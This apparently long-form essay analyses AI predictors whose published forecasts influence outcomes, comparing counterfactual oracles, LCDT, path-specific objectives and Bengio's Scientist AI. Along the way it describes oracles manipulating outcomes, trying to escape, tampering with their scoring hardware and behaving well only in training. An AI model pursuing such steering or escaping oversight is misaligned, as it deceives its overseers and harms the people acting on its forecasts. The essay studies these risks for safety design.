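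| How the model chooses its published forecast | Original town | Changed town |
|---|---|---|
| As if nobody will read it | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| So that it will be correct once published | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| To minimise its expected squared error | 1 | 0 |
| To keep shortages at 60% of weeks | 0.6 | 0.8 |

When the prompt includes the formula, the task is partly an algebra exercise, and a model might solve it but still ignore its own influence without one. The experiment should therefore include realistic questions, such as whether a bank will suffer a run, where the model has to work out for itself that publishing its forecast could affect the outcome. It should also include questions where publication can't affect the outcome, such as how much rain will fall next week. If the rainfall forecasts shift too, the model is probably just becoming more cautious when it reads the word "published".

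Questions with several correct forecasts would be even more revealing, because the model could choose any of them and still be correct. Suppose investors fund a startup only if the published forecast is above 0.5. The startup succeeds with probability 0.9 if they fund it and 0.2 if they don't, so both 0.9 and 0.2 are correct forecasts. A predictor that minimises its expected squared error would publish 0.9, with an error of 0.09 instead of 0.16. If the researchers changed the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, it would publish 0.1, and the startup would go unfunded and probably fail. A model that chose whichever correct forecast helped the founder would publish 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. That would also be steering, and training a model to be helpful might well produce it.

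The model may realise that the town is invented and behave differently than it would with real readers. To reduce this problem, researchers could run a game in which volunteers see the model's forecasts and decide whether to buy imaginary petrol for small amounts of real money. Researchers could then truthfully tell the model that people will act on its forecasts. They could also use the model's internals to measure whether it recognises that it is being tested, since its responses are a poor guide to this.

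Repeating the experiment at each stage of training would show which stage causes any change. A model finetuned only on old forecasting questions would be especially useful to test, because Hudson lists such training among the ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence. If that model's published forecast for the petrol town were 1 instead of 0.4, that would be direct evidence that training on fixed records can produce a predictor that steers.

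## Can a predictor be made to answer as if nobody will read the answer?

In the experiment proposed for forecasters, some of a model's forecasts stay sealed until the week is over. Sealed forecasts can also be used to train a predictor. The aim is for it to report what would happen if nobody read its answer, even when thousands of people are about to read it.

In a 2012 online discussion, one participant suggested that an oracle should predict what would happen if it printed a blank page, and give that prediction as its answer. It could also predict what would happen once people read the answer, and add a warning if the two predictions differed by much. In the petrol town, it would put the chance of a shortage at 0.4 and warn that publishing this number raises the chance to 0.5.

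Telling an oracle what to predict isn't enough if its training rewards something else. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a reward that an oracle maximizes by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

### Scoring only the hidden answers

Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. The operators ask a question that a later measurement will settle, such as whether the town will run short of petrol next week.
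2. The oracle stores its answer where nobody can see it.
3. A random draw decides whether the answer stays hidden. The probability of this is small, for example 1 in 10.
4. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
5. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the operators read the answer.

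Suppose the draw hides a forecast *p* with probability *h*, and the score is the squared error. The oracle's expected penalty is then

*h* × [(*p* − 0.4)² + 0.24] + (1 − *h*) × 0.

The bracket contains 0.4 whatever *p* is, because in those weeks no driver has seen the forecast. The best forecast is therefore 0.4 for any nonzero *h*, however small. In general, the best answer is the expected outcome given that the answer stays hidden. The consequence-aware predictor published 1 because this made shortages more predictable. Here, publishing 1 doesn't improve the predictor's score in the weeks when people read the forecast, and it raises its expected loss by 0.36 in the weeks when they don't.

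Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, is trying to escape, and could give at least one answer that would lead to its release. Escaping still earns it nothing, because it receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. But the oracle must be unable to predict or influence the draw that decides whether people read its answer. If it could predict that people would read a particular answer, it would expect zero whatever it said, so its reward would no longer discourage a manipulative answer.

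A small simulation compares this design with some alternatives. An oracle forecasts a number between −5 and 5. As in the earlier example of retraining towards a worse forecast, publishing either −2 or 4 leads to outcomes that match the forecast on average, but outcomes vary much more after 4. Publishing 2.5 corrupts the measurement so that the measured error is zero. In the counterfactual version, the draw hides one forecast in ten and the public sees a 0 instead. Outcomes then average 1, with a variance of 1, so the expected squared error of a hidden forecast *x* is (*x* − 1)² + 1. The oracle learns to answer 1 because that minimizes this error.

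| How the oracle chooses | Where it ends up | Expected squared error once published |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all past outcomes | 4 in 69% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Tries the 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| Tries 101 values, 0.1 apart, and keeps the best | 2.5 | 0, by cheating |
| Averages only the outcomes of hidden rounds | 1 | 2 |

The counterfactual oracle never learns to cheat, because a forecast of 2.5 can't corrupt anything while it is hidden. But its published forecasts are less accurate than those of the oracle that tried 11 numbers. When it publishes 1, outcomes average 2.

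The answer also depends on what people see in place of a hidden forecast. If the petrol town's notice board is blank in those weeks, the oracle learns to answer 0.4, assuming drivers don't take the blank board as a bad sign. If the board shows 0, the oracle learns to answer 0.3, and if it shows 0.5, the oracle learns to answer 0.55. If the town hall puts up the last published forecast again, the oracle's answers gradually approach 0.6, as they did under ordinary retraining.

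### What the training costs

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) restates the design in machine learning terms. Developers can train the predictor on correct answers with ordinary supervised learning, as long as its output can't influence those answers. They keep training it while it is in use, on randomly chosen examples.

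Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that the draw matters because it happens after the predictor answers. Any question may turn out to be a training question, so a predictor that can't foresee the draw can't behave well only in training. Training on old records doesn't offer this protection, because predictors that would publish 0.4, 0.6 and 1 can all do equally well on them. On live questions with the draw, when the forecast stays hidden, the predictors that answer 0.6 and 1 lose on average 0.04 and 0.36 more than the one that answers 0.4.

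Hudson and Treutlein warn that this training can be slow and expensive. To estimate a shortage rate of 40% with a standard error of five percentage points, the oracle needs about 96 hidden weeks. If the draw hides one week in ten, collecting them would take more than 18 years. A company that forecasts for a thousand similar towns could collect as much data in a week, but many important questions don't have thousands of similar cases.

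Hiding more forecasts would speed up the learning, but the town would go without a forecast more often. If the mayor exempted urgent weeks from the draw, nobody would test the predictor in the weeks that matter most, and a predictor that recognised those weeks could behave differently in them.

Questions that take years to settle make the scarcity worse. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes that developers ask a model to predict its own next prediction and score it against that prediction, using the real outcome only at the last step. This would provide scores much sooner. But to combine it with a counterfactual oracle, developers would probably have to hide the whole chain of predictions until the real outcome is known. Otherwise, people could read one of the predictions and change the outcome.

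Someone must also make sure there is an outcome to score. If doctors ask whether a new treatment works and the draw hides the answer, they still have to test the treatment.

### An accurate forecast of a different world

Even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle gives forecasts that are wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If it was public, each company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction.

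The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. For a company with a hidden profit of 6, it publicly predicted 6, and the company then made 7.8. The only correct public prediction would have been 10.5. Across all 26 companies, a network that predicts every hidden profit exactly has a mean squared error of about 19 on its public predictions.

Whether this matters depends on what the forecast is for. Someone deciding whether to build a second filling station may well want to know how often the town would run short without any forecasts. A driver who wants to know the chance of a shortage this week needs a different number. A newspaper will probably print 0.4 without explaining it.

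The operators can measure the oracle's influence by comparing the hidden weeks, 40% of which have shortages, with the other weeks, 50% of which do. The bank that retrained its credit model could not make such a comparison.

### Asking the question again

People are most likely to feel the lack of a forecast when the question is important. Suppose the draw hides the oracle's answer, and the mayor then asks a second oracle and publishes its answer. The first answer is still hidden, but a published forecast can now affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn operators not to ask a second oracle a question whose answer the draw has hidden. A participant in the 2012 discussion had already raised this problem.

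The petrol town shows the effect if each oracle's answer has a 1 in 10 chance of staying hidden. If the mayor asks only one more oracle, the second one answers 0.4. When the first oracle's answer stays hidden, there is a 90% chance that people read this 0.4, which makes a shortage 50% likely. The first oracle's best answer is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49. If the mayor instead keeps asking identical oracles until one answer is public, a forecast always appears, so hiding answers achieves nothing and the best answer for all of them is 0.6.

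Hudson and Treutlein point out that information about a hidden answer can also leak through logically connected questions. If the draw hides the chance of a shortage, the mayor could ask how many litres will be left on Sunday. Operators can reduce this leakage by asking related questions together and making one draw for all of them, but they would have to recognise every related question in advance.

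### Two companies with one oracle each

Using several oracles can undo the protection even if nobody repeats a question. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast assumes that nobody will see it but that people will see the other company's.

Suppose the probability of a sharp price rise is 0.3 + 0.5*m*, where *m* is the average of the public forecasts, or 0.4 if no forecasts are public. OpenAI and DeepMind each separately hide one forecast in ten. If DeepMind's oracle answers 0.4, the best answer for OpenAI's oracle is 0.49. The best answer for DeepMind's oracle is then about 0.53, and the oracles eventually settle at about 0.56, close to the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.6. If each company hid only one forecast in a hundred, the oracles would settle at about 0.596.

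Neither oracle chooses an answer for its effects, and each is right about the quarters in which its own forecast stays hidden. But together they end up near the forecast a single predictor would reach if its developers retrained it on everything. With twenty such companies, hiding any one forecast would make almost no difference. If several forecasts could come true, as with the founder's startup, the oracles could settle on any stable one, and where they started may determine which.

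The companies could fix this by sharing a random draw, so that both forecasts stay hidden in the same quarters. Both oracles would then answer 0.4. But the arrangement would have to cover every predictor that responds to the others and whose forecasts people read, including those of competitors who don't want to cooperate.

Another option, suggested by Byrnes, is to ask about a world without any oracles. Ruling out only one oracle wouldn't be enough, because people in that world might build another and ask it the same question. But a world without oracles might not produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI, for example, even if it produced useful research on making AI safe. It is also unclear how to train an oracle on such a world, since no random draw can settle a question in a world where oracles are impossible.

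Hudson and Treutlein suggest showing a forecast from a simple forecaster with fixed probabilities whenever the oracle's forecast is hidden. In the petrol town, the notice board could show 0.5 in those cases, and the oracle would answer 0.55. The mayor would have less reason to ask again, because the board would always show a forecast. The oracle must not influence which simple forecaster its operators choose, or it could affect the outcome through that choice.

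### Could a capable model find self-fulfilling answers anyway?

A counterfactual oracle's training never rewards a self-fulfilling answer, so knowing that such answers exist doesn't give the model a reason to publish one. Some people object that a very capable model could work out from first principles that they exist, which is surely true, since anyone who understands bank runs can. But if the model answered 0.6 because 0.6 would come true if published, it would lose accuracy in the weeks when its answer is hidden, and it can't tell in advance which weeks those are.

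In a more elaborate version of the objection, an oracle that completes pieces of text considers the possibility that a hostile AI has taken over the world and studied the oracle's internal workings. In this scenario, the AI has filled the solar system with copies of a completion that turns the oracle hostile when the oracle reads it. Because there are so many copies, the oracle judges this completion the most likely one, writes it, and becomes hostile. Hiding the answer from people wouldn't prevent this, because the oracle reads its own text.

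One reader replied that this was far-fetched, and that they would much rather have worries of this kind than the more convincing ones about AI agents. The reply seems reasonable, because the oracle would have to give this story more weight than every ordinary explanation of the text, and the story includes no reason why it would.

A more ordinary difficulty is that a trained model may not aim for the answer that its reward scores highest. In a reply to Dai, Alex Turner pointed out that a physical machine computes the score, and that the oracle might be able to tamper with that machine. Dai had expected a simple comparison inside a secure computer to be hard to tamper with. But a model that aims to minimise its *recorded* error and one that aims to minimise its *actual* error behave identically in training if neither gets a chance to tamper. Even the second model could reduce its error by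 breaking out and changing the outcome to match its answer. Dai concluded that developers need a model that minimises its error while disregarding any influence it has on the outcome, and thought this a rather unnatural thing for training to produce.

The oracle must also disregard later questions. Suppose that publishing 1 instead of 0.4 would make each of the next 50 weeks slightly easier to predict, reducing the expected squared error by 0.01 a week. If the draw hides one forecast in ten, publishing 1 raises the oracle's expected penalty by 0.036 this week and lowers it by about 0.045 over the later weeks. An oracle that optimizes its total score would therefore exaggerate, even though only hidden answers are scored.

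### Treating other people's decisions as fixed

Designers could try to change how the system makes decisions instead of hiding its answers. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* starts from *causal decision theory*, which recommends the action with the best expected effects according to a causal graph. Before choosing, an LCDT agent (the L stands for "lonely") cuts the last arrow in every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to its own future decisions. It then treats those decisions as independent of what it does now, though it can still expect its actions to affect physical objects.

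One test problem for LCDT shows why this could be useful. An agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer watches it, or in deployment, where nobody does. Misbehaving earns 4 points in deployment but only 1 in training, where the overseer then stops the agent. An ordinary planner has a reason to behave well for a while, hoping to reach deployment. An LCDT agent doesn't believe that its behaviour affects the overseer, so it has no reason to wait. It misbehaves at once and the overseer catches it, as its designers want.

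In the petrol town, LCDT removes the incentive to publish 1, because the predictor assumes that its choice of forecast can't change what drivers do. It still has to assume that drivers respond to some forecast, so it uses a prior over its own decision, meaning what it expects to publish before it chooses. If it expects to publish *q*, it calculates the probability of shortages as *f*(*q*) and publishes that. An expectation of 0.4 leads to a forecast of 0.5. If the expectation is accurate, both it and the forecast are 0.6. LCDT therefore prevents exaggeration but not self-fulfilling forecasts, and where several forecasts could come true, the prior may determine which one the predictor publishes.

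*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* does not specify how to compute this prior, and the choice of method makes no difference in the problems it considers. The choice matters here because the score depends directly on the forecast and also on the drivers' decisions.

An LCDT agent is also much less capable. It has no reason to ask someone to open a door, since it assumes the request will have no effect. If a person grades its answers, the agent rates all answers equally. An automatically scored oracle avoids this problem, but an assistant would not.

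An agent that assumes it can't affect people's decisions can still manipulate them by changing what those decisions lead to. Suppose someone is about to press one of two buttons. The agent can swap the wires so that each button does what the other did. It would have no reason to hide the wiring, since it doesn't think anyone would react, so overseers might notice this in training. It can also pursue long-term plans that don't depend on anyone else's decisions, such as building an automatic factory.

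All of this requires a world model in which someone has labelled the agents. If the model represents a driver as a collection of moving parts, LCDT doesn't cut any arrow to the driver's decision, so the protection disappears. A network trained on human writing might learn to pick out agents by itself, but this is only a hope. Hudson and Treutlein equate consequence-blindness with following LCDT, and say that nobody yet knows how to make training more likely to produce it.

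### Leaving out chosen causal paths

Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives let the designer choose which effects to exclude. In the petrol town, the designer could treat the drivers' behaviour as the "delicate" part of the world and a blank notice board as the default. The best forecast is then 0.4, the same as the counterfactual oracle's. The designer calculates how drivers would have behaved if the board were blank, whereas the counterfactual oracle's operators actually leave it blank and observe what drivers do.

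Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the robot can push into a river. A robot that maximises its score pushes them in. A robot whose objective treats the person as still standing on the path gains nothing from pushing them, so it takes the long way. If it knocks the person in by accident, it takes the short way, because it responds to changes in the delicate part (here, the person's position) but has no reason to cause them.

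To use such an objective, designers have to estimate what would have happened to the delicate part. They can simulate it under a policy they trust. If they can't, they can use a rule for how it normally changes or hold it at its present value. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify these effects. In a simulator, designers can make the extra assumptions they need, but with real people those assumptions may be wrong. For a single petrol forecast, designers can get the missing data by hiding the answer. Over many weeks, drivers' past reactions affect what they do later, so hiding one week's forecast doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had never seen any.

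Developers can at least train such systems in simulation. Farquhar and colleagues used the simulated news site on which Krueger and colleagues had tested population-based training, and treated users' interests, but not their loyalty to the site, as delicate. All three ways of estimating the default reduced the change in interests and left loyalty free to change, as intended. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

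The users' interests still changed. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed them somewhat. An accurate recommender shows a user the same topic more often, so it changes their interests faster, even without an incentive to.

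## Can training be closed to the consequences of a predictor's answers?

Counterfactual oracles and path-specific objectives both try to keep a system's own influence out of its score. A more drastic option is to fix the training data in advance and keep the effects of published answers from influencing training at all. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a design, called the Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its answers, but its developers never train it on those effects or select it for them. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit organisation, compares it to a scientist who reports the best explanation of the evidence and doesn't try to change what happens next.

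Fixed data alone would not be enough. In the petrol town, predictors that would publish 0.4, 0.6 and 1 can all do equally well on the old records. Bengio and colleagues deal with this by having the Predictor estimate how likely a shortage would be under each possible forecast, while a separate program, the Scaffold, decides which forecast to publish.

### What the Predictor learns

A model that learns to continue human writing may also learn to imitate the writers' goals. To avoid this, software labels every item of data before training. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs are labelled as facts. Almost everything else is labelled as a claim that some source made at a certain time. If the mayor announces that the town has plenty of petrol, the data record only that the mayor said so. Whether the claim is true is a hidden variable, which the Predictor estimates from how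 well the claim helps to explain all the other records. Users then ask whether the town has petrol, rather than what a mayor would say about it.

The training target is a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior that favours short causal models of the world and gives more weight to the models that explain the data best. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor's answers match this posterior on every question. No real network will achieve that, and the posterior can be wrong if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of model allowed.

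Training is *consequence-invariant* if no loss, update or selection step depends on the real, predicted or desired effects of a Predictor's answers. For example, developers can't select the checkpoint whose public forecasts turned out most accurate, because publishing those forecasts may have made them come true.

The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next. This makes it harder for the Predictor to carry out a plan over many answers, and means that it can behave differently after training only if the questions look different.

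### A published answer as an intervention

Someone who sees a forecast of 0.9 on the town's notice board might infer that the forecaster has heard about a strike at the refinery. But if they know that a prankster posted the number, they learn nothing about the refinery and need only consider how drivers will react to the number. The prankster's forecast is an *intervention*, which statisticians write as do(forecast = 0.9).

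Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat its own published answers in this way. Setting the forecast may change its beliefs about the future but not about the past. A Predictor that knew the petrol town's reaction function would give these estimates:

| What the notice board shows | Estimated chance of a shortage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 |

Each row has exactly one right answer, so the training target involves no fixed point. A consequence-aware predictor selected the last row because shortages are easiest to predict there. The Scientist AI Predictor doesn't choose which row becomes real, so this incentive doesn't apply. Training may simulate an answer's effects, but no learning signal may pass back through the simulated answer into the Predictor.

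The old records cover only the first row, so the Predictor's answers for the other rows would be guesses without further evidence. Bengio and colleagues assume that the same causal mechanisms operate in the past and the future. Under that assumption, evidence about how drivers responded to other public warnings would help. They also suggest creating small artificial situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the data.

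### Who chooses what to publish?

The Scaffold normally looks for a forecast *q* that the Predictor would still give if *q* were public. In the petrol town, that forecast is 0.6. If no such forecast exists, the Scaffold can publish one that comes as close as possible to meeting this condition.

At the school that helps students with forecasts below 0.7, a student with a forecast of 0.7 gets no help and has a 60% chance of graduating, so the forecast misses by 0.1. With a forecast of 0.699, the same student gets help and has an 80% chance, so the forecast misses by 0.101. The rule selects 0.7 because its error is smaller by 0.001, and the student goes without help.

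Bengio and colleagues require every such choice to follow explicit, audited criteria. Acceptable criteria include how far a forecast misses, performance on fixed data and the predicted risk of harm. In the bank example, where depositors would make a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 come true, a Scaffold that lists bank runs as harmful could publish 0.1. The Scaffold would then be steering the outcome, but it would do so under a written rule, in a program that people can read.

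The criteria may not settle every case. All three of the founder's self-fulfilling forecasts have zero error, and a list of catastrophes probably won't include the failure of one startup. The answer could then depend on the order in which the Scaffold happens to try the candidates.

The Scaffold also uses the Predictor as a *Guardrail*, which withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. The rise is measured in log-odds, which for a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If the harm is a petrol shortage, leaving the notice board blank gives log-odds of −0.41 and publishing a forecast of 0.6 gives +0.41, a rise of 0.81. With a made-up threshold of 0.5, the Guardrail would block the forecast, and with a threshold of 1 it would allow it. The comparison assumes that silence is the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues note that settings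 where silence carries its own risks need a separate analysis.

### Relabelling the future

Even without an explicit reward for consequences, a training process could accidentally favour some futures over others. Bengio and colleagues therefore define consequence-invariance formally, using symmetry. Some ways of relabelling the possible futures leave the past and the prior unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. Consequence-invariant training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike. A Predictor can also satisfy the condition, and Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior does.

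Their example is a counter that moves one step left or right along a line. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step is to the right, that becomes the actual probability. The prior treats left and right alike, so a Predictor that satisfies the condition and gives a 70% chance of a step right at position −3 must give 30% at position +3. It therefore can't steer the counter towards +5, which would require making a step right more likely than a step left at both positions.

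Such a Predictor could still push the counter towards zero, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because zero is its own mirror image. It could also push the counter away from zero on both sides by always forecasting a 75% chance of a step further out. This would reduce its expected squared error from 0.25 to about 0.19. So the symmetry doesn't rule out a preference for predictable worlds, since that preference favours neither left nor right. The training loss would still penalise this Predictor, because the posterior in this example is 50% at every position.

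The condition constrains little where the world has no such symmetry. In the petrol town, drivers react differently to forecasts of plenty and forecasts of shortage, so swapping the two outcomes isn't allowed. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the condition is hard to check from a Predictor's behaviour, and that they have not fully worked out how it relates to the simpler ban on rewarding consequences.

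### A bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor

If training reached the posterior exactly, we would only need to know whether the posterior is safe to use. Real training does not reach it exactly, and some imperfect Predictors might be dangerous. The main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor.

The designers specify a harmful event and a limit on how much the whole deployment may raise the event's log-odds, compared with never answering. A Predictor is *dangerous* if its answers would raise the log-odds past that limit even with the Guardrail in place. These probabilities come from the posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count.

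Next, sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random starting weights. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

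The bound holds within each band because the share of dangerous Predictors there starts at *R*<sub>shell</sub> or less, and training multiplies it by at most *C*<sub>bad</sub>. The overall probability is an average over bands, so it can't exceed *R*<sub>shell</sub> × *C*<sub>bad</sub> either.

As a made-up example, if at most one random Predictor in a trillion is dangerous within any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, then the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a billion. If training could make them a trillion times as common, the bound would be 1, which would rule nothing out.

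The theorem formally requires only that *C*<sub>bad</sub> is finite. If there are finitely many bands, this is almost automatic, because training can't raise any share above 100%. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how small the two numbers are. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues consider a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Guardrail checks. They suppose that severely harming 100 healthy users would require the Predictor to wrongly approve about 100 replies to each. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10<sup>−20000</sup>. They present the numbers as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio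 similarly argues that goal-directed predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

That estimate depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose one Predictor in a million has misunderstood what manipulation is, and this single mistake makes it approve all 10,000 replies. The share of Predictors that approve every reply is then one in a million, which is larger than the estimate that assumes independence by a factor with almost 20,000 digits. A hidden goal would also produce many errors from one cause.

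An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. Treat a Predictor's errors as an arrow with one coordinate for each question, and let the length of the arrow represent its loss. Suppose there are 10,000 questions and 100 of them matter for the harm. An arrow pointing in a random direction has, on average, 1% of its squared length in those 100 coordinates. If a Predictor becomes dangerous only when they hold at least 5%, the appendix's formula puts the probability below 10<sup>−89</sup>. (These figures are also made up.)

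Training can undo this advantage if something it responds to, such as the slope or curvature of the loss, happens to distinguish dangerous Predictors from harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of the factor by which this raises the bound to grow with the number of questions that matter for the harm, not the total number. In the example, a logarithm of 200, or two per relevant question, would raise the bound to about 0.2%. At 2.1 per relevant question, the bound would exceed 1. They have far more than 10,000 questions in mind, which would leave a larger margin.

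A real network uses the same weights to answer many questions, so its errors don't point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues accept that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes.

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that hard prediction problems favour systems that plan for consequences. If so, dangerous Predictors might be common in the bands with the lowest loss. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is a maximum over all bands, so one such band would be enough to make the bound useless.

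This objection only partly succeeds. A Predictor that plans internally but answers honestly isn't dangerous under the definition. To be dangerous, it has to underestimate harm when answering the Guardrail's queries, and the training loss must give these queries substantial weight. But the penalty could still be tiny. If training weights a trillion questions equally, 10,000 completely wrong answers add at most 0.00000001 to the average squared error. This Predictor's loss would be almost the same as an honest one's, and safety would depend on such combinations of errors being rare.

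I think the argument depends most on that premise and on the claim that training doesn't favour dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing both by training many Predictors from random starting points, searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses, and checking whether their gradients differ from those of harmless ones. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

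A simpler result doesn't rely on the rarity argument. If enough computation brings the Predictor close to the posterior, and using the posterior with the Guardrail is safe, then using the trained Predictor is safe too. This result avoids both *C*<sub>bad</sub> and *R*<sub>shell</sub>, but only in the limit.

### What the safety case leaves out

Both results assume that the posterior is safe to use. The Guardrail checks one answer at a time, and many answers that each carry an acceptable risk could together carry an unacceptable one. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone deploying the system must check the combined risk separately. The prior and the data also have to be neutral, and somebody has to describe the harmful event properly.

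The rarity argument covers harms that need many coordinated errors, or very large ones. But one forecast can start a bank run, and if the Predictor underestimates that risk through an ordinary mistake, the bound does not protect the depositors.

The software that labels the data does not exist yet; Bengio and colleagues specify what it must do but give no finished algorithm. They also don't start the Predictor from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned from unlabelled text. The Predictor's builders would therefore have to train a large model from scratch, using a method nobody has tried at that scale.

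The Predictor might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting it *eliciting latent knowledge*. The design includes an Explainer, which proposes statements that could account for the evidence, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. This puts some of the reasoning into words that people can inspect. But a network may have internal representations that no statement captures. In principle, a goal-directed process among them could produce coherent explanations while biasing the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same rarity argument to conclude that this is improbable.

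The guarantees cover only a single Predictor. If there are several Scientist AIs, the correct forecast for each depends on what the others publish, so they could push one another towards a self-fulfilling forecast, as the two companies' counterfactual oracles did. Bengio and colleagues leave this case to future work.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a response to an earlier version of the proposal, argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. It also objects to the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. This objection is weaker against the 2026 design, which also models the Predictor's own published answers.

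The same essay's other main concern is that Bengio has not thought through what would happen if his project succeeded, and that a Scientist AI would run into the alignment failures of agentic AI. The guarantees don't prevent anyone from building the Predictor into an agent, so this concern remains. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, treat the Predictor as one safeguard among several. For example, if an agent proposed to install a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the chance that the patch would interrupt an essential service, and other software would control what the agent could access.

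### Does the next training run reopen the loop?

A Predictor that never learns from new data will soon be out of date. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record what happened after deployment and use those records as ordinary observations in a later training run, so the effects of published answers can still enter training.

In the petrol town, the result depends on the labels. Suppose the first Predictor assumes that forecasts have no effect, so the Scaffold publishes 0.4 and shortages occur in 50% of weeks. If the new records don't mention the forecast, the second Predictor learns only that shortages have become more common. Its successors then drift towards 0.6, as an ordinary retrained forecaster does.

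If the records do include the forecast, the second Predictor can learn that a blank board leads to shortages in 40% of weeks and a forecast of 0.4 leads to shortages in 50%. It might predict 50% for any forecast, in which case the Scaffold publishes 0.5 and shortages rise to 55%. The third Predictor has two points on the reaction function, and a straight line through them gives the correct forecast of 0.6. The town still has shortages in 60% of weeks, but the Predictor keeps its estimate of 40% for a blank board, so the Guardrail can measure how much harm the forecast does.

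A Predictor's answers can affect the data used in a later training run, but this doesn't reward a Predictor for its influence. Developers compare the second run's checkpoints on records that the first Predictor affected, so no checkpoint gets credit for something it caused.

The safety argument requires neutral data, though, so it gets weaker with each run. After the first run, earlier Predictors have helped to shape the data, and if one of them was dangerous, it may have left misleading records for its successors. Even if every run starts from neutral data, the risks add up. For example, if the risk were one in a million per run, the total risk over 100 runs would be up to one in 10,000.

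The Scaffold's choice of forecast can also persist because it affects the data used to train later Predictors. If the Scaffold keeps publishing 0.1 for startups like the founder's, the new records contain many failures and no cases in which investors heard 0.9. Later Predictors then have no better evidence than the first one had about what would have happened if investors had heard 0.9.

Even if the training code never refers to consequences, competition between companies could still select predictors by the consequences of their answers, as it could with the two sellers of petrol forecasts. Bengio and colleagues rule out using deployment outcomes to select future Predictors, but that rule is harder to keep in a company whose customers compare results than in a training program.

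### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig considers his proposal complementary to the Scientist AI and wants to remove the choice the Scientist AI leaves to the Scaffold. People consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them, so he doesn't try to prevent that influence.

He rejects the counterfactual solution because someone who asks how likely an event is "assuming I never learn this answer", and then reads the answer, is no longer in the world the answer describes. The objection is fair for drivers, but not for someone deciding whether to build a second filling station.

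Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities. Let *f*(*C*) be the probability of the event once the oracle announces the set *C*. Obviously, *f*(*C*) should belong to *C*, but more than one set can meet this requirement. In the founder's case, {0.1} and {0.9} both qualify. The whole range from 0 to 1 always qualifies but gives her no information.

He therefore imposes a stronger condition. Readers may narrow the answer down to any part of *C* and act on that part, or ignore it altogether. *C* must consist of exactly the probabilities that could result. In symbols,

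*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* },

where ignoring the answer corresponds to the empty set and gives the probability without any information. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle reports that one. If the answer can't affect the event, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

### The interval for the petrol town

Sets of this kind can have gaps, so Heitzig also gives a version in which the answer must be an interval. He proves that, under two conditions, the interval runs from the probability without information to the value that repeated forecasting would reach starting from that probability.

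The petrol town meets the condition on single forecasts, since 0.3 + 0.5*p* is continuous and never falls as *p* rises. The other condition is that when drivers hear a range, their reaction must lie between the lowest and highest reactions to the individual numbers in it. The reaction function covers only single forecasts, so it doesn't determine whether this condition holds. It does hold if, for example, drivers who hear "between 40% and 60%" behave as if they had heard 50%.

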